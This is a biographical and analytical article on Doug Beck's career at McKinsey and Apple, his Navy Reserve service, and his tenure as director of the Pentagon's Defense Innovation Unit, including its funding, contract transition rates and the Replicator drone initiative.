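# Doug Beck: from Apple executive and Navy reservist to director of the Defense Innovation Unit

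## Education, consulting and Apple, to 2023

Douglas A. Beck is an American business executive and US Navy Reserve officer who directed the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office, from May 2023 to August 2025. He came to DIU from Apple, where he was a vice president in charge of sales. The Navy Reserve is the part-time branch of the US Navy, and its members hold civilian jobs but can be called to active duty. Beck pursued both careers for about 26 years before he took the DIU post, and he served in Iraq and Afghanistan in 2006 and 2007, in the middle of his business career.

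DIU finds commercial technology and tests it for military use. When part of the armed forces has a problem, companies propose solutions, and DIU pays the companies it picks to build prototypes. It then tries to find a lasting military buyer for the ones that work. In *Outpacing China*, his written testimony to a House committee, Beck (2024) said the military needs such an office because private companies now lead in 11 of the 14 technologies the Pentagon counts as critical. Ash Carter, then Secretary of Defense, founded DIU in 2015. Its headquarters are in Silicon Valley, and in 2023 it also had offices in Austin, Boston, Chicago and the Pentagon, according to Washington Technology's *Apple VP appointed to lead Defense Innovation Unit*. Between June 2016 and September 2023 it awarded 450 prototype contracts worth $1.7 billion. When it announced a change in its formal status in January 2026,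 the Defense Innovation Unit (2026) said its core mission was still to speed up the military's adoption of commercial and "dual-use" technology, meaning technology with both civilian and military uses.

### Yale, Oxford, McKinsey and Schwab

Beck earned a bachelor's degree summa cum laude at Yale and an M.Phil. in international relations at Oxford, where he was a Rhodes Scholar. CNAS's *Douglas A. Beck*, the fullest of his published biographies, lists both degrees without years and does not give his field of study at Yale.

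Beck sits on the board of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Institutions usually get biographies like its biography of him from the person described, and they reuse each other's wording. *Douglas A. Beck*, published by the United States Studies Centre (USSC) in Sydney, describes Apple in the same words as the CNAS biography, including a comma where a full stop should be. Agreement between two such pages is therefore weak confirmation, and news reports from the time are better evidence where they exist. For the years before Apple, the biographies are almost the only sources.

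The next available date after Oxford is 2000, when the management consultancy McKinsey & Company elected Beck a partner while he was living in Shanghai. CNAS calls him one of the youngest partners in the firm's history but does not give his age. At McKinsey he also became co-leader of the global strategy practice, which advises companies on their overall direction, and led other practices in the United States and Asia. VetsinTech's *Doug Beck*, a profile from a group for veterans in the technology industry, says he co-led the strategy practice from Asia, while CNAS does not give a location for that job.

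Beck's earlier postings in Asia are relevant to his career at Apple, which sent him to Tokyo soon after hiring him. In April 2023 the Pentagon said he had lived and worked in Asia for more than fifteen years, in Japan, China, Hong Kong, Korea, Singapore and Indonesia. He spent about five of those years with Apple and presumably much of the rest with McKinsey, although no biography gives a breakdown.

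Beck moved from McKinsey to Charles Schwab, the American brokerage firm, as senior vice president and chief strategy officer. His biographies give his title and the year he left, 2009, but not when he arrived or what he did there. It is also unclear whether McKinsey or Schwab employed him when he deployed in 2006.

### Japan and the DOCOMO launch

Beck joined Apple in 2009. According to the Pentagon's announcement of his DIU appointment, reproduced in Intelligence Community News' *Doug Beck tapped as DIU director*, he reported directly to the chief executive, Tim Cook, from the day he joined. But Cook became chief executive only in August 2011, according to Apple's *Executive Profiles*. Before that, Cook was chief operating officer and ran Apple's worldwide sales, so Beck may well have reported to him throughout.

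His first large job at Apple was running Northeast Asia, in practice Japan and South Korea, from Tokyo. Apple World Today's *DIUx gets a new reserve unit led by Apple VP* dates his stay there from 2010 to 2014, while CNAS and USSC both say he spent "five years resident in Tokyo." Nobody has published the months, but the two versions are compatible if he arrived early in 2010 and left late in 2014, or if the five years are a count of calendar years.

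The main commercial event of that period was Apple's agreement with NTT DOCOMO, Japan's largest mobile carrier, which had about 60 million customers and had not sold the iPhone before then. In July, Gruber (2013), who writes about Apple, quoted a Reuters report that linked this refusal to a net loss of 3.2 million users to DOCOMO's two domestic rivals over four and a half years. DOCOMO's chief executive, Kaoru Kato, was still defending the policy that week. The company had built its own services around its phones and wanted to protect them.

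Two months later DOCOMO relented, and on September 10, 2013 it and Apple announced that it would sell the new iPhone 5s and 5c from September 20. Early in 2014 an analyst at the market research firm Kantar Worldpanel estimated that Apple had more than 40% of sales on the DOCOMO network, a figure that AppAdvice's *Apple's Japan Sales Chief Switches To North America* (2014) reprinted.

Beck's part in the DOCOMO deal is unclear. The joint press release, Apple (2013), quotes Cook and Kato and does not mention him. AppAdvice wrote that Beck was "sure to have played a significant role." That is a reasonable inference from his job title, since the head of Apple's Japanese business would probably have had some part in its largest Japanese deal. But the public record does not show who opened the talks, who settled the terms or what finally changed DOCOMO's mind. Apple came closest to crediting him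 in May 2014, when a spokeswoman, Kristin Huguet, said Beck had "done a great job helping to grow" the business in Japan and Korea, without mentioning DOCOMO.

The sales figures also make it hard to attribute Beck's success in Japan to this one agreement. Apple's net sales there rose 26% in fiscal 2013, from $10.9 billion to $13.8 billion, and another 11% in fiscal 2014, to $15.3 billion (Apple, 2015). The yen was falling against the dollar, so growth in yen was higher in both years. Apple's fiscal year ends in late September, so almost all of the faster growth came before DOCOMO began selling the iPhone. On the day the deal was announced, Cook said the iPhone was already the top-selling smartphone in the country. Beck's business was already doing very well when the deal opened up the largest group of customers it had not reached.

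### North America and worldwide sales

In May 2014 Zane Rowe, Apple's head of North American sales, left after about two years, and Apple gave the region to Beck in addition to Japan and Korea. Rowe had previously been chief financial officer of the airline group United Continental. AppAdvice described the North American job as covering sales to large companies, schools, retailers and phone carriers. Sharma, who reported the change for Reuters, could not find out why Rowe left or when Beck would start.

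Commentators at the time saw the move as a reward for Beck's work in Japan. MacRumors (2014) contrasted sales in Japan under Beck with those in North America, which had fallen slightly from the year before. Cook blamed the fall largely on a shortage of the iPhone 5s, but he was speaking about a single quarter. Over fiscal 2014, Apple's sales grew 11% in Japan and 4% in the Americas.

In 2016, when Apple World Today reported that he would lead a reserve unit for DIU, Beck was Apple's vice president for North America and Northeast Asia. By August 2018 his territory had grown again, to "Americas and Northeast Asia," which adds Latin America. Bloomberg's *Meet the People Helping Tim Cook Run Apple* (2018) used that title in a list of 15 vice presidents it considered crucial to the company, picked from the dozens below Apple's best-known leaders. Its short entry on Beck is the best outside description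 of his daily work. He made sure products were selling in the right places, and he coordinated the deals that put Apple's devices into stores and businesses across his regions. Those regions did not include China in 2018, which had its own vice president, Isabel Ge Mahe.

While responsible for the Americas and Northeast Asia, Beck also co-led Apple's sales and business development worldwide, according to Health Evolution's *Doug Beck*, an undated speaker's biography from that period. His counterpart was Mike Fenger, who had joined Apple from Motorola in 2008 and whom Bloomberg listed in 2018 as vice president for iPhone sales. They seem to have divided the work partly by product and partly by place, with Fenger responsible for iPhone sales everywhere and Beck for a set of countries. The exact division of authority, especially over iPhone sales in Beck's regions, is not public.

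### Did his regions bring in half of Apple's revenue?

*Doug Beck*, a profile from the 21st Century China Center at the University of California, San Diego, describes Northeast Asia and the Americas as "geographies representing roughly half of Apple's revenue." This is easy to check because Apple reports net sales by region. Two of its segments, the Americas and Japan, roughly match Beck's territory.

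In fiscal 2014, sales were $80,095 million in the Americas and $15,314 million in Japan, according to the annual report figures as Apple restated them in January 2015. Together, the two regions accounted for $95,409 million of the company's $182,795 million in sales, or 52.2%.

Beck took on North America only in the later part of that year, however, so fiscal 2015 is a fairer test. The table adds up fiscal 2015's four quarters, using the results Apple published in the spring and autumn of 2015. The last row covers October 2016 to March 2017 and comes from Apple's sheet for the second quarter of fiscal 2017.

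| Period | Americas ($m) | Japan ($m) | Sum ($m) | All of Apple ($m) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2014 | 80,095 | 15,314 | 95,409 | 182,795 | 52.2% |
| Fiscal 2015 | 93,864 | 15,706 | 109,570 | 233,715 | 46.9% |
| Fiscal 2017, first half | 53,125 | 10,251 | 63,376 | 131,247 | 48.3% |

"Roughly half" is therefore accurate, although the segments don't match Beck's territory exactly. The Americas segment includes Latin America, which was not in Beck's title at first, so the sum is somewhat too high for the early years. Beck's territory also included South Korea, which is in the Rest of Asia Pacific segment that the table leaves out. Adding that entire segment, which also includes Australia, would raise the fiscal 2015 share only to 53.3%, so leaving out South Korea makes little difference.

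A more important qualification is that the share includes sales Beck did not manage. From fiscal 2015, Apple counted sales from its own stores in each region's total, and it restated the 2014 figures the same way. Those stores had a separate head, Angela Ahrendts. The profile's wording, which attributes the revenue to the regions, is therefore more careful than a claim that Beck personally brought in half of Apple's revenue.

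The combined share of Apple's sales from the Americas and Japan fell from 52.2% to 46.9% in fiscal 2015, Beck's first full year in charge of North America, because sales in Greater China grew much faster, from $31.9 billion to $58.7 billion. The drop doesn't reflect badly on him, since sales grew 17% in the Americas and slightly in Japan. It would be equally wrong to credit him with the 17%, because Apple had introduced the iPhone 6 just before the year began and sales rose nearly everywhere.

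The same profile wrongly says Beck was at Apple "from 2009 to 2013," probably a typo for 2023, the end date CNAS and USSC give. News reports confirm the later date. Apple promoted him in May 2014, Bloomberg profiled him as a serving vice president in 2018, and he was still at Apple when the Pentagon named him DIU director in April 2023. The profile is also inconsistent with itself, since he could not have led the Americas before 2014.

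### Education, health and government

Beck's last post at Apple was vice president for worldwide education, health and government, which followed his job covering the Americas and Northeast Asia (CNAS, 2023). He changed jobs sometime between August 2018, when Bloomberg still listed him in the regional post, and April 2023. No published source gives a more precise date, and Apple seems to have made no announcement.

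Gurman (2023), in *Apple sales executive Doug Beck leaves for role at US Defence Department*, described Beck's work at Apple as managing sales to governments, health institutions and schools. The Pentagon's announcement used loftier language, about "purpose-driven businesses" and "institutions of public impact," and left out the word "government." Gurman's description is more informative because it shows that Beck had sold to public bodies before running an office that helps the military buy technology. Gurman did not name the governments, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon was a customer. The size of the business is also unknown, because Apple reports sales by region and by product, without separate figures for schools, hospitals and public agencies.

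According to Gurman, in April 2023 Beck was still one of fewer than 20 people who reported directly to Cook, and one of Apple's two sales chiefs, alongside Fenger, who ran product and enterprise sales. This suggests that giving up half of Apple's sales territory for a group of institutional customers was not a step down, or at least does not support calling it one. Apple has never explained why Beck changed jobs or whether he asked to.

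Gurman reported Beck's departure as one of a series of senior exits from Apple, including those of the executives in charge of industrial design, online retail and sales in emerging markets. In a brief statement, Apple supported his "public service" and wished him well. Heise's *Changes in Apple's European management* reported in 2025 that Fenger, who had led sales jointly with Beck, took over Beck's share and became vice president for all sales.

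## Navy Reserve service and the first work with DIU, to 2019

Beck joined the Navy in about 1997. No published biography gives the year, but Bertuca (2023), in *Apple exec named new DIU chief, unit elevated*, quoted the Pentagon as saying in April 2023 that he had "nearly 26 years of service," which suggests he joined in the middle or second half of 1997. Consistent with that, Beck spoke of "nearly twenty-seven years in the Navy" about a year later, at a meeting in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Series on Emerging Technology, U.S. Foreign Policy, and World Order*. He had therefore served for about three years when McKinsey made him a partner in 2000. There is no public information on his specialty or on whether he began on active duty or went straight into the reserve.

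### Iraq, Afghanistan and Hawaii

Beck deployed to Iraq and Afghanistan in 2006 and 2007 with "a joint special operations task force," according to a Pentagon announcement reproduced by Intelligence Community News. Such a task force is temporary and includes special operations troops from more than one service. The Pentagon did not name the task force or describe Beck's job in it. Beck told the Council on Foreign Relations meeting that he was in Ramadi, the capital of Iraq's Anbar province, in November 2006. Insurgents held much of the city that year. He also said he had spent "a lot of my life" in the special operations community, so his connection with it probably went beyond this one tour.

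Beck's Bronze Star Medal, Combat Action Ribbon and Presidential Unit Citation come from the deployment, according to an older, undated biography from CNAS. The military gives the Bronze Star for either heroism or meritorious service in a combat zone, and no biography specifies which Beck received it for. The Navy reserves the Combat Action Ribbon for people who took an active part in fighting and performed satisfactorily under enemy fire, so Beck saw combat during the tour. The Presidential Unit Citation honors a whole unit for extraordinary heroism against an armed enemy.

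Beck has also received the Defense Superior Service Medal twice. The Pentagon gives it for superior service in a position of significant responsibility. The older CNAS biography, written after he left Tokyo in 2014, does not list it, so he probably received both awards later, perhaps for the units he commanded. Nobody has published the citations.

Beck was a commander in 2016 and a captain by April 2023. A Navy captain ranks equally with an Army colonel, one step below the admirals. The date of his promotion is not public. Linda Lourie, a former general counsel of DIU who chaired the Council on Foreign Relations meeting, remembered him as "a part-time Navy captain" in the earliest days of DIU's reserve unit. He may have been promoted while leading the unit, or Lourie may have used his later rank.

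Beck's other known command was a large joint reserve unit at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, which supported US Indo-Pacific Command, the headquarters for American forces in the Pacific and much of Asia. By his own account, he spent most of his naval career in that region and also worked there as a civilian for much of that time. The Pentagon has not given the unit's name, its size or the years he led it. Neither the older CNAS biography nor Carter's introduction of Beck in 2016 mentioned the command, which suggests he took it later, possibly after he gave up the DIU unit in 2019.

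### The founding and relaunch of DIU

After he came home from Iraq, Beck said, he learned about In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in startups on behalf of the CIA and other agencies, and was "super excited about it." The Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, or DIUx, which Carter announced in April 2015, gave him a chance to work on a similar problem for the military. Beck told the Council that he helped set it up, first as a civilian adviser to Carter and to Admiral James Winnefeld, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and then as a reservist. Winnefeld left that post in the summer of 2015, so Beck must have been involved within the first few months.

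DIU's ambitions were modest then. As Beck remembered it, the test was whether anyone from the Pentagon or Silicon Valley came to a meeting and got any value from it, and too often they did not.

Carter replaced the unit's first leaders, career official George Duchak and Rear Admiral Brian Hendrickson, a Navy SEAL, after about eight months. Senior defense officials told reporters that the new leaders would have experience in both the technology industry and the Pentagon. Breaking Defense, a trade news site, took this as a clear hint that Duchak and Hendrickson had not understood how to work with entrepreneurs. Critics had made the same complaint from the start. David Slayton, a research fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told the site during Carter's visit the previous August that the military's approach was "too traditional."

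The relaunch took place in Mountain View, California, on May 11, 2016, according to Carter's own text and the Pentagon's news story, though the U.S. Department of Defense's *DIUx 2.0*, a fact sheet from later that year, gives May 10. Carter's text, in the Belfer Center's *What's Next for DoD's First Start-Up*, described a group of partners in place of a single director. Raj Shah, an F-16 pilot in the Air National Guard who had founded and run a technology company, became managing partner. The other partners were Isaac Taylor from Google, the cybersecurity entrepreneur Vishaal Hariprasad and Chris Kirchhoff, a former White House strategist. Carter also announced a second office, in Boston, and a request for $30 million in new funding.

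The most important change inside the Pentagon was that DIU would now report directly to the Secretary of Defense and largely bypass the acquisition bureaucracy. "I can't afford to have everybody do that," Carter said in the Air Force Reserve Command's *Carter Announces Version 2.0 of Defense Innovation Unit Experimental* (2016). He wanted to show how much the office mattered to him and to speed up decisions. DIU later lost this direct line and regained it only in 2023, when Beck became director.

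Carter then introduced a "first-of-its-kind reserve unit" led by Beck. He described Beck as a decorated combat veteran who worked for Apple "in his civilian life." Beck stayed at Apple throughout his time with the unit.

Opinion of DIU was lukewarm elsewhere in the military. On the day of the relaunch, deputy chief information officers of the armed services discussed DIU on a panel in Washington. Janice Haith of the Navy saw "some value" in it, Gary Wang of the Army said that "the potential is there," and Brigadier General Dennis Crall of the Marine Corps thought it was too early to judge. Two experts at CNAS were much warmer and praised Carter for correcting the experiment early. CNAS was not entirely independent of DIU, however, since Beck had joined its board in 2015.

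### The joint reserve component

Beck's unit, which the Pentagon's later biographies call DIU's joint reserve component, was based on the observation that many part-time service members already worked in technology companies and that the military was making little use of what they knew.

Shah explained the plan at a conference in November 2016. Reservists would stay in their own cities and civilian jobs, and DIU would call on them as needed for similar work. *Defense Innovation Unit Calls on Guard, Reserve to Expand Nationally* (Pellerin, 2016) reports his example of a reservist who runs a security operations center, the team that watches a company's networks for attacks, at a very large firm in the Midwest. Shah suggested that this reservist could do security for DIU instead of "driving a tank on the weekend."

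The plan also had a practical reason. Companies in 32 states had applied to work with DIU, which had offices in only three. Kirchhoff had told reporters in September that opening large offices in every technology center would be difficult, and that reservists and National Guard members were the best way to expand.

Austin, Texas, was the first trial. DIU took space in Capital Factory, a local startup incubator, instead of opening its own office. Christy Abizaid, a former Pentagon and National Security Council official, led the site, but most of the staff were to be reservists and Guard members who already worked at Austin technology companies. According to Breaking Defense's *DIUX Lite* (2016), they would report to Beck and serve the usual 39 days a year of reserve training. The first to join was Samantha Snabes, an Air National Guard intelligence officer who had co-founded a 3D printing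 company and worked at NASA.

The site's reporter, Sydney Freedberg, asked Carter whether part-time staff in borrowed rooms amounted to "DIU(X) Lite." Carter replied that the Austin office was "not 'lite'" but "tailored to the strengths of this area," where many people had both military and technology experience. His reply explained why DIU had started in Austin better than it addressed whether part-timers could do the work. Fifty reservists serving 39 days a year each supply only 1,950 days, about as much as eight full-time employees. The unit could be worth having only if its members brought knowledge and contacts that full-time staff lacked.

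Nobody seems to have published the unit's size under Beck. The Defense Innovation Unit (2024) put its strength at "nearly 50" in October 2024, when Beck, by then DIU's director, appointed Shah to lead the unit.

The unit's own projects are just as hard to identify, because the published results are for DIU as a whole. DIU had signed five agreements worth $3.5 million by September 2016 and 12 contracts worth $36 million by November. It was buying small drones that could map caves and tunnels without GPS, software to find extremist images among millions of social media posts, and wind-powered drones that could stay at sea for months. Its new process for choosing companies and funding prototypes, the Commercial Solutions Opening, could deliver money within 60 days of a proposal. Beck's reservists may have advised on any of this work, but no public account connects them with a particular contract.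 Reviewers of *Unit X*, Shah and Kirchhoff's 2024 book about their time at DIU, picked out two early successes that were also projects of the whole office: an app for coordinating air strikes on the Islamic State and small satellites for watching North Korea.

### Did the unit begin in 2015 or 2016?

In April 2023 the Pentagon said Beck had "founded and led" DIU's "joint reserve component from inception in 2015 through 2019." CNAS uses nearly the same wording. But Carter presented the unit as new in May 2016, and six months later Shah was still saying, "We're setting up a new reserve unit across the services."

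The two versions can be reconciled. Carter recalled in 2016 that he had promised from the outset to staff DIU partly with reservists, and Beck was advising him in 2015, so the biographies may count from when the unit was being planned. "Inception" could also refer to the founding of DIU itself in 2015. The statements from 2016 are better evidence of when the unit started work, since Carter and Shah made them at the time and had no reason to make it seem newer than it was. Based on those statements, Beck led a working unit for about three years, not four.

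Congress authorized the arrangement by law on December 20, 2019, at the end of Beck's last year with it. The U.S. Code's *Joint reserve detachment of the Defense Innovation Unit* (2019) allows the Secretary of Defense to assign reservists to each DIU office. The services are to choose people with private-sector experience in fields such as engineering, business and cybersecurity. Their duties include analyzing commercial technology, suggesting it as an alternative to what the military already uses, and helping military commands build prototypes quickly. This is close to what Shah had described in 2016, although under the law the Secretary "may" establish the detachment but does not have to. In May 2025 two members of Congress, Zach Nunn and Pat Ryan, proposed changing the wording to "shall establish and maintain," according to Defense One's *Bill aims to lock in DIU's dual-use reservist corps*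 (2025).

### Serving executives as advisers

Beck was still working for Apple while he led a unit that advised the Pentagon on buying technology, and many of his reservists worked for companies that might want the Pentagon's business. Nobody seems to have publicly called this a conflict of interest at the time. Carter presented Beck's job at Apple as a qualification and did not mention whether he would stay out of decisions that affected the company. DIU was mainly looking for young companies new to military work, so Apple was an unlikely bidder, but that would not have been true of every reservist's employer.

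The Army faced this objection in 2025, when it commissioned technology executives with no military background into a reserve unit called Detachment 201. *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) reported warnings from several officials that future deals with the executives' companies could look like favoritism. Beck, by contrast, had been in the Navy for about 19 years when Carter gave him the DIU unit.

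### Advisory posts

Beck also advised the government as a civilian. The Pentagon said in 2023 that he had formally or informally advised senior military and civilian leaders for more than 15 years, so he had started by early 2008, soon after his deployment. He sat on the Chief of Naval Operations Executive Panel, a nonpartisan group that advises the Navy's highest-ranking officer on policy. His later biographies say he advised three Chiefs of Naval Operations and leaders of the special operations community, but do not name them. He also lectured on strategy and innovation to admirals and generals at the Naval Postgraduate School.

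He was an appointed member of the Secretary of State's Foreign Affairs Policy Board. A planning document released by the U.S. Department of State (2017) limited the board to 25 members from both parties, with distinguished backgrounds in diplomacy, development or national security. Most or all were to be "special government employees," a legal category for people who work a limited number of days a year, with or without pay. Beck's biographies do not mention pay for any of these posts or give the dates of his term on the board. By April 2023 he was also a mentor in a Commerce Department program for leaders, which Secretary Gina Raimondo had set up.

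## Director of the Defense Innovation Unit, 2023 to 2025

DIU had been without a permanent director for about seven months when Beck got the job. Michael Brown, who had run it for four years, left in September 2022 and complained of "benign neglect" by the Pentagon's leaders, according to Defense One's *Apple VP Named New Director of Defense Innovation Unit*. Brown's deputy, Mike Madsen, filled in. On April 4, 2023, Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin named Beck director and put DIU directly under himself. Since 2018 its director had reported to the under secretary for research and engineering.

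Austin's memo gave Beck better access to the Pentagon's leaders, but Army Technology reported that the under secretary, Heidi Shyu, would continue to provide DIU's administrative and personnel support. Beck started on May 1 and had 90 days to give Austin an assessment of DIU and a plan.

A later secretary could have reversed the memo, and DIU had already lost its direct reporting line once, after Carter left. Congress made a reversal harder with Section 913 of the fiscal 2024 defense authorization act, which became law on December 22, 2023. The section made the director a Principal Staff Assistant, a senior official who reports directly to the secretary. The resulting statute, *Defense Innovation Unit* in the U.S. Code, also lets the director advise the secretary without clearing the advice with anyone else in the Pentagon. Section 913 took effect 180 days after enactment, in June 2024, when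 Beck had been in the job for more than a year. It required DIU to coordinate the Pentagon's other work on commercial technology, but it did not let Beck order the Army, Navy or Air Force to buy anything.

### Why the military bought so few of DIU's prototypes

Beck's plan, DIU 3.0, aimed mainly to get the armed services to buy more of what DIU had tested. DIU announced it inside the Pentagon in August 2023, and CNAS published his public version in February 2024. CNAS seldom publishes outside authors, and Beck had been on its board until 2023.

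In *DIU 3.0*, Beck (2024) divided the unit's history into three phases. In the first, DIU got the military and technology companies talking to each other again. In the second, it showed that commercial products could solve military problems and that the Pentagon could get prototypes quickly. The third phase was to field those products in numbers large enough to affect a war. Beck admitted that this had rarely happened, even when a prototype closely matched what troops needed.

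One cause was the budget calendar. Beck told the House Armed Services Committee in February 2024 that a successful prototype could wait at least two years for the money to buy it, because the services plan their spending so far ahead. Another cause was that prototypes often used short-term research funds while large purchases used procurement funds, so a company that won the first had no assurance of the second. A large contractor can usually survive the wait, but a startup may not.

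The other cause was that companies could not tell what the Pentagon wanted or whether it would ever order much of it. Beck called the Pentagon's demand signal "muddled" and said entrepreneurs and investors were largely right to see the department as a bad business partner. He thought plenty of private money was available. Investors were holding back because they saw little prospect of large orders, and some were lukewarm even about DIU's best-known projects, such as the commercial space services that Ukraine was using.

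Beck thought the problem was urgent because of China. He wrote that Xi Jinping had told the Chinese military to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, while many of the Pentagon's big weapons programs would not deliver until the 2030s. Commercial technology could arrive sooner, and he wanted it to complement those programs rather than replace them.

### Staff, partners and flexible money

Beck wanted DIU to become what he called a "disrupter-on-the-team," helping the services instead of embarrassing them from outside. He placed staff with the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces in a region or for a specific mission. At Indo-Pacific Command, a DIU official became deputy director and chief technology officer of a new office for speeding up technology projects. Another advised the European Command group that supports Ukraine. Their job was to learn what commanders lacked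 and tell them what companies could already supply.

This work needed people with what Beck called "dual fluency," an understanding of both the technology industry and the military. He told Congress they were both DIU's greatest asset and its most pressing problem. Many would accept a large pay cut to join, but few would wait months or years for a job offer.

Beck also said that DIU would take on a project only if a service had agreed that it wanted to buy the product in quantity if the prototype succeeded. By May 2025 every project needed such a partner, either a service or another large buyer such as Special Operations Command. This should prevent many prototypes that no one buys, but it also gives the services an early veto, and they have resisted useful technology before. Kathleen Hicks, who was Deputy Secretary of Defense for most of Beck's tenure, and her speechwriter Aaron Sherman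 recall in *Move Fast and Scale* (2026) that Robert Gates, as Secretary of Defense, struggled to persuade Air Force leaders that Predator and Reaper drones belonged in their future. A DIU that needed the Air Force's agreement might have had trouble starting a project like that.

The third remedy was money that DIU could spend freely, and Congress gave Beck far more than the Pentagon had asked for. DIU and its components had $87 million in fiscal 2022, $185 million in fiscal 2023 and $983 million in fiscal 2024, according to *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). (C4ISRNET (2024) put the 2023 figure at $191 million, the amount Congress first approved.) About $589 million of the 2024 money was for fielding, and DIU could use it for research, purchases or other costs. Previously, DIU's military partners had paid more than 90% of the cost of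 its prototypes.

Hicks and Sherman credit much of the increase to House appropriators, especially Ken Calvert, who chaired the defense subcommittee and wanted a stronger DIU. The staff did not grow to match, and in January 2025 the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, found that DIU still had too few people and too little infrastructure for its task (Albon, 2025, *Trump's Pentagon should expand innovation hub, tech panel says*).

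Beck later asked Congress to give the services similar freedom by funding "portfolios of record," or broad classes of fast-moving technology, and letting officials choose the exact products later. He argued that nobody can name the right product two or three years ahead if it does not exist yet. Senate appropriators had already rejected a similar but broader Pentagon request in July 2023. They said that a blanket power to start programs outside the yearly budget review would undermine Congress's constitutional control of spending, and that the Pentagon was not fully using the flexibility it already had. Beck answered by promising Congress more information about how DIU spent its money.

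### The Army's small drones

Beck's favorite example of flexible funding was a project to supply small reconnaissance drones to Army companies, which are units of up to 200 soldiers. DIU put in $15 million from its fiscal 2024 fielding money so that the Army could test and deploy the drones before its own budget could cover them. The Army would then budget for larger purchases in later years. In *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, Beck (2025) said this took the Army "from idea to initial fielding in just six months." He compared it with an average of two to five years for Middle Tier Acquisition, one of the Pentagon's faster ways of buying equipment.

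Beck did not say when the six months began, but he may have been counting from the arrival of the money. Congress released the spending bill that created DIU's fielding money in March 2024, and the Army announced the companies it had chosen about six months later, in September. He cannot have been counting from the idea, because in a footnote he dated the Army's formal requirement to June 2023, at least nine months before DIU had the $15 million to spend.

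Even so, the case supports his main point. The Army needed drones, suitable ones were on the market, and DIU's money let the Army begin without waiting for another budget. But $15 million was only about 2.5% of DIU's fielding money for that year, and the harder test was whether the Army would go on to buy drones in large numbers. In May 2025 Beck said DIU was still working with the Army to speed up the funding.

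### Contracts and transitions

DIU chose most of its companies through the Commercial Solutions Opening, the competition it had used since 2016. Companies enter with a paper or slide deck, usually no more than five pages or 15 slides. DIU invites the best to pitch and then negotiates contracts with the winners. If a prototype works, the military can order production from the same company without holding another competition, which is the main attraction for small firms.

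DIU aimed to award a contract within 60 to 90 days. GAO found that DIU missed the 90-day limit on 85% of its awards between fiscal 2016 and 2023, and took about 172 days on average. Most of those awards came before Beck became director. DIU kept the target but told the auditors that it was an ideal and not achievable in the near term.

Beck gave running totals for these contracts in both of his House testimonies. The cover of the second is dated May 6, 2024, but the year should be 2025, since Beck refers in the testimony to Secretary Pete Hegseth and to events in April 2025.

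| Total since 2016 | Testimony of February 2024 | Testimony of May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype contracts | 450 | 531 |
| Value | $1.7 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Companies | 390 | 411 |
| Transition rate | 51% | 56% |

The first column runs to September 2023. The second almost certainly runs to September 2024, because Beck said that DIU awarded 81 contracts in fiscal 2024, which is the difference between 450 and 531. Those 81 contracts were worth $404 million, a little over half of the rise in value. Earlier contracts may have grown, or DIU may have changed how it measured them.

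It does seem to have changed the reported share of recipients that were "nontraditional" contractors, companies that do little or no business under the Pentagon's full accounting rules. Beck put that share at 71% in 2024 and over 91% in 2025. Even if all 81 new contracts had gone to such companies, the share would have reached only about 76%.

DIU counts a transition when a successful prototype leads to a production or service contract with a government buyer. According to GAO, DIU calculated its 51% transition rate only from projects with at least one finished prototype, not from all 450 contracts. There were 62 transitions by September 2023, equal to 14% of all contracts, and the 13 that Beck reported for fiscal 2024 would leave that share almost unchanged. But 14% is too harsh a measure, because many prototypes were unfinished and DIU often pays several companies to work on a problem when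 the military may need only one of them.

A transition rate also doesn't measure how much the military buys, whether troops use the product or how long the purchase takes. An order for ten drones counts the same as an order for ten thousand. The Navy finished testing two small underwater vehicles in 2019 and awarded a production contract for one of them in 2023, which counts as a success despite the four-year gap. Beck told Congress that the first 62 transitions had a combined ceiling of $5.5 billion, but a ceiling is the most the government may spend under a contract, and actual orders can be much smaller.

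A higher transition rate isn't always better, either, because an office could easily exceed 50% by backing only safe products. DIU officials told GAO that a rate of about 50% reflected a reasonable amount of risk. Beck had written that DIU's old measures needed to change because DIU 3.0 was about large-scale use. DIU planned to set new performance goals by February 2024, but it still had none in September, and GAO concluded that it could not tell whether the strategy was working. DIU accepted GAO's recommendations. In his May 2025 testimony, a little over two months after the audit came out, Beck still gave Congress the transition rate as one of his main figures.

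### Replicator

The Replicator initiative was the first large test of Beck's strategy. Hicks and her adviser Joy Shanaberger developed it in June and July 2023, while Beck was finishing his 90-day assessment. On August 28 Hicks announced that the military would field thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, to offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops. The systems would be "attritable," meaning cheap enough for commanders to risk losing them.

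Hicks and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs chaired the steering group. Beck was a member, set its agenda, and ran the working group that met between its sessions. DIU's main job was to bring together the many offices that could delay a project and get them to work at the same time rather than in sequence. The services proposed the systems and led most of the buying. Beck told Congress in 2025 that DIU had "led" Replicator, while Hicks and Sherman write that DIU was never in charge of the military's autonomous systems. Both descriptions are fair if "led" means "coordinated", but Beck had less control over the result than his title might suggest.

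In February 2024 Beck wrote that Replicator was "on track" to deliver what Hicks had promised, on her schedule. It was early to say so, because the Pentagon had only recently asked Congress to let it move $300 million from other programs, which Beck said it needed to get started. The Pentagon added $200 million from the fiscal 2024 budget. The systems it chose included the Switchblade 600, a small flying munition that circles until it finds a target, and reconnaissance drones from Anduril and Performance Drone Works.

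Beck was still optimistic in May 2025, three months before the deadline, telling the House subcommittee that Replicator would field "multiple thousands" of systems that summer. Elsewhere in the same testimony, he made the much weaker promise that it would "begin to field" systems then.

The military had received hundreds of systems, not thousands, by the August target. The best public source is T.S. Allen, an Army officer who ran the first part of Replicator at DIU until early that summer. He said at an August 21 event, recorded in Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), that his team had delivered hundreds of drones and had thousands more on contract. The exact number is classified, according to The Washington Times (2025), and the Pentagon declined to give DefenseScoop any figures for *DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative* (2025). Deliveries may have sped up after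 Allen left, but the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) reported only hundreds by the deadline.

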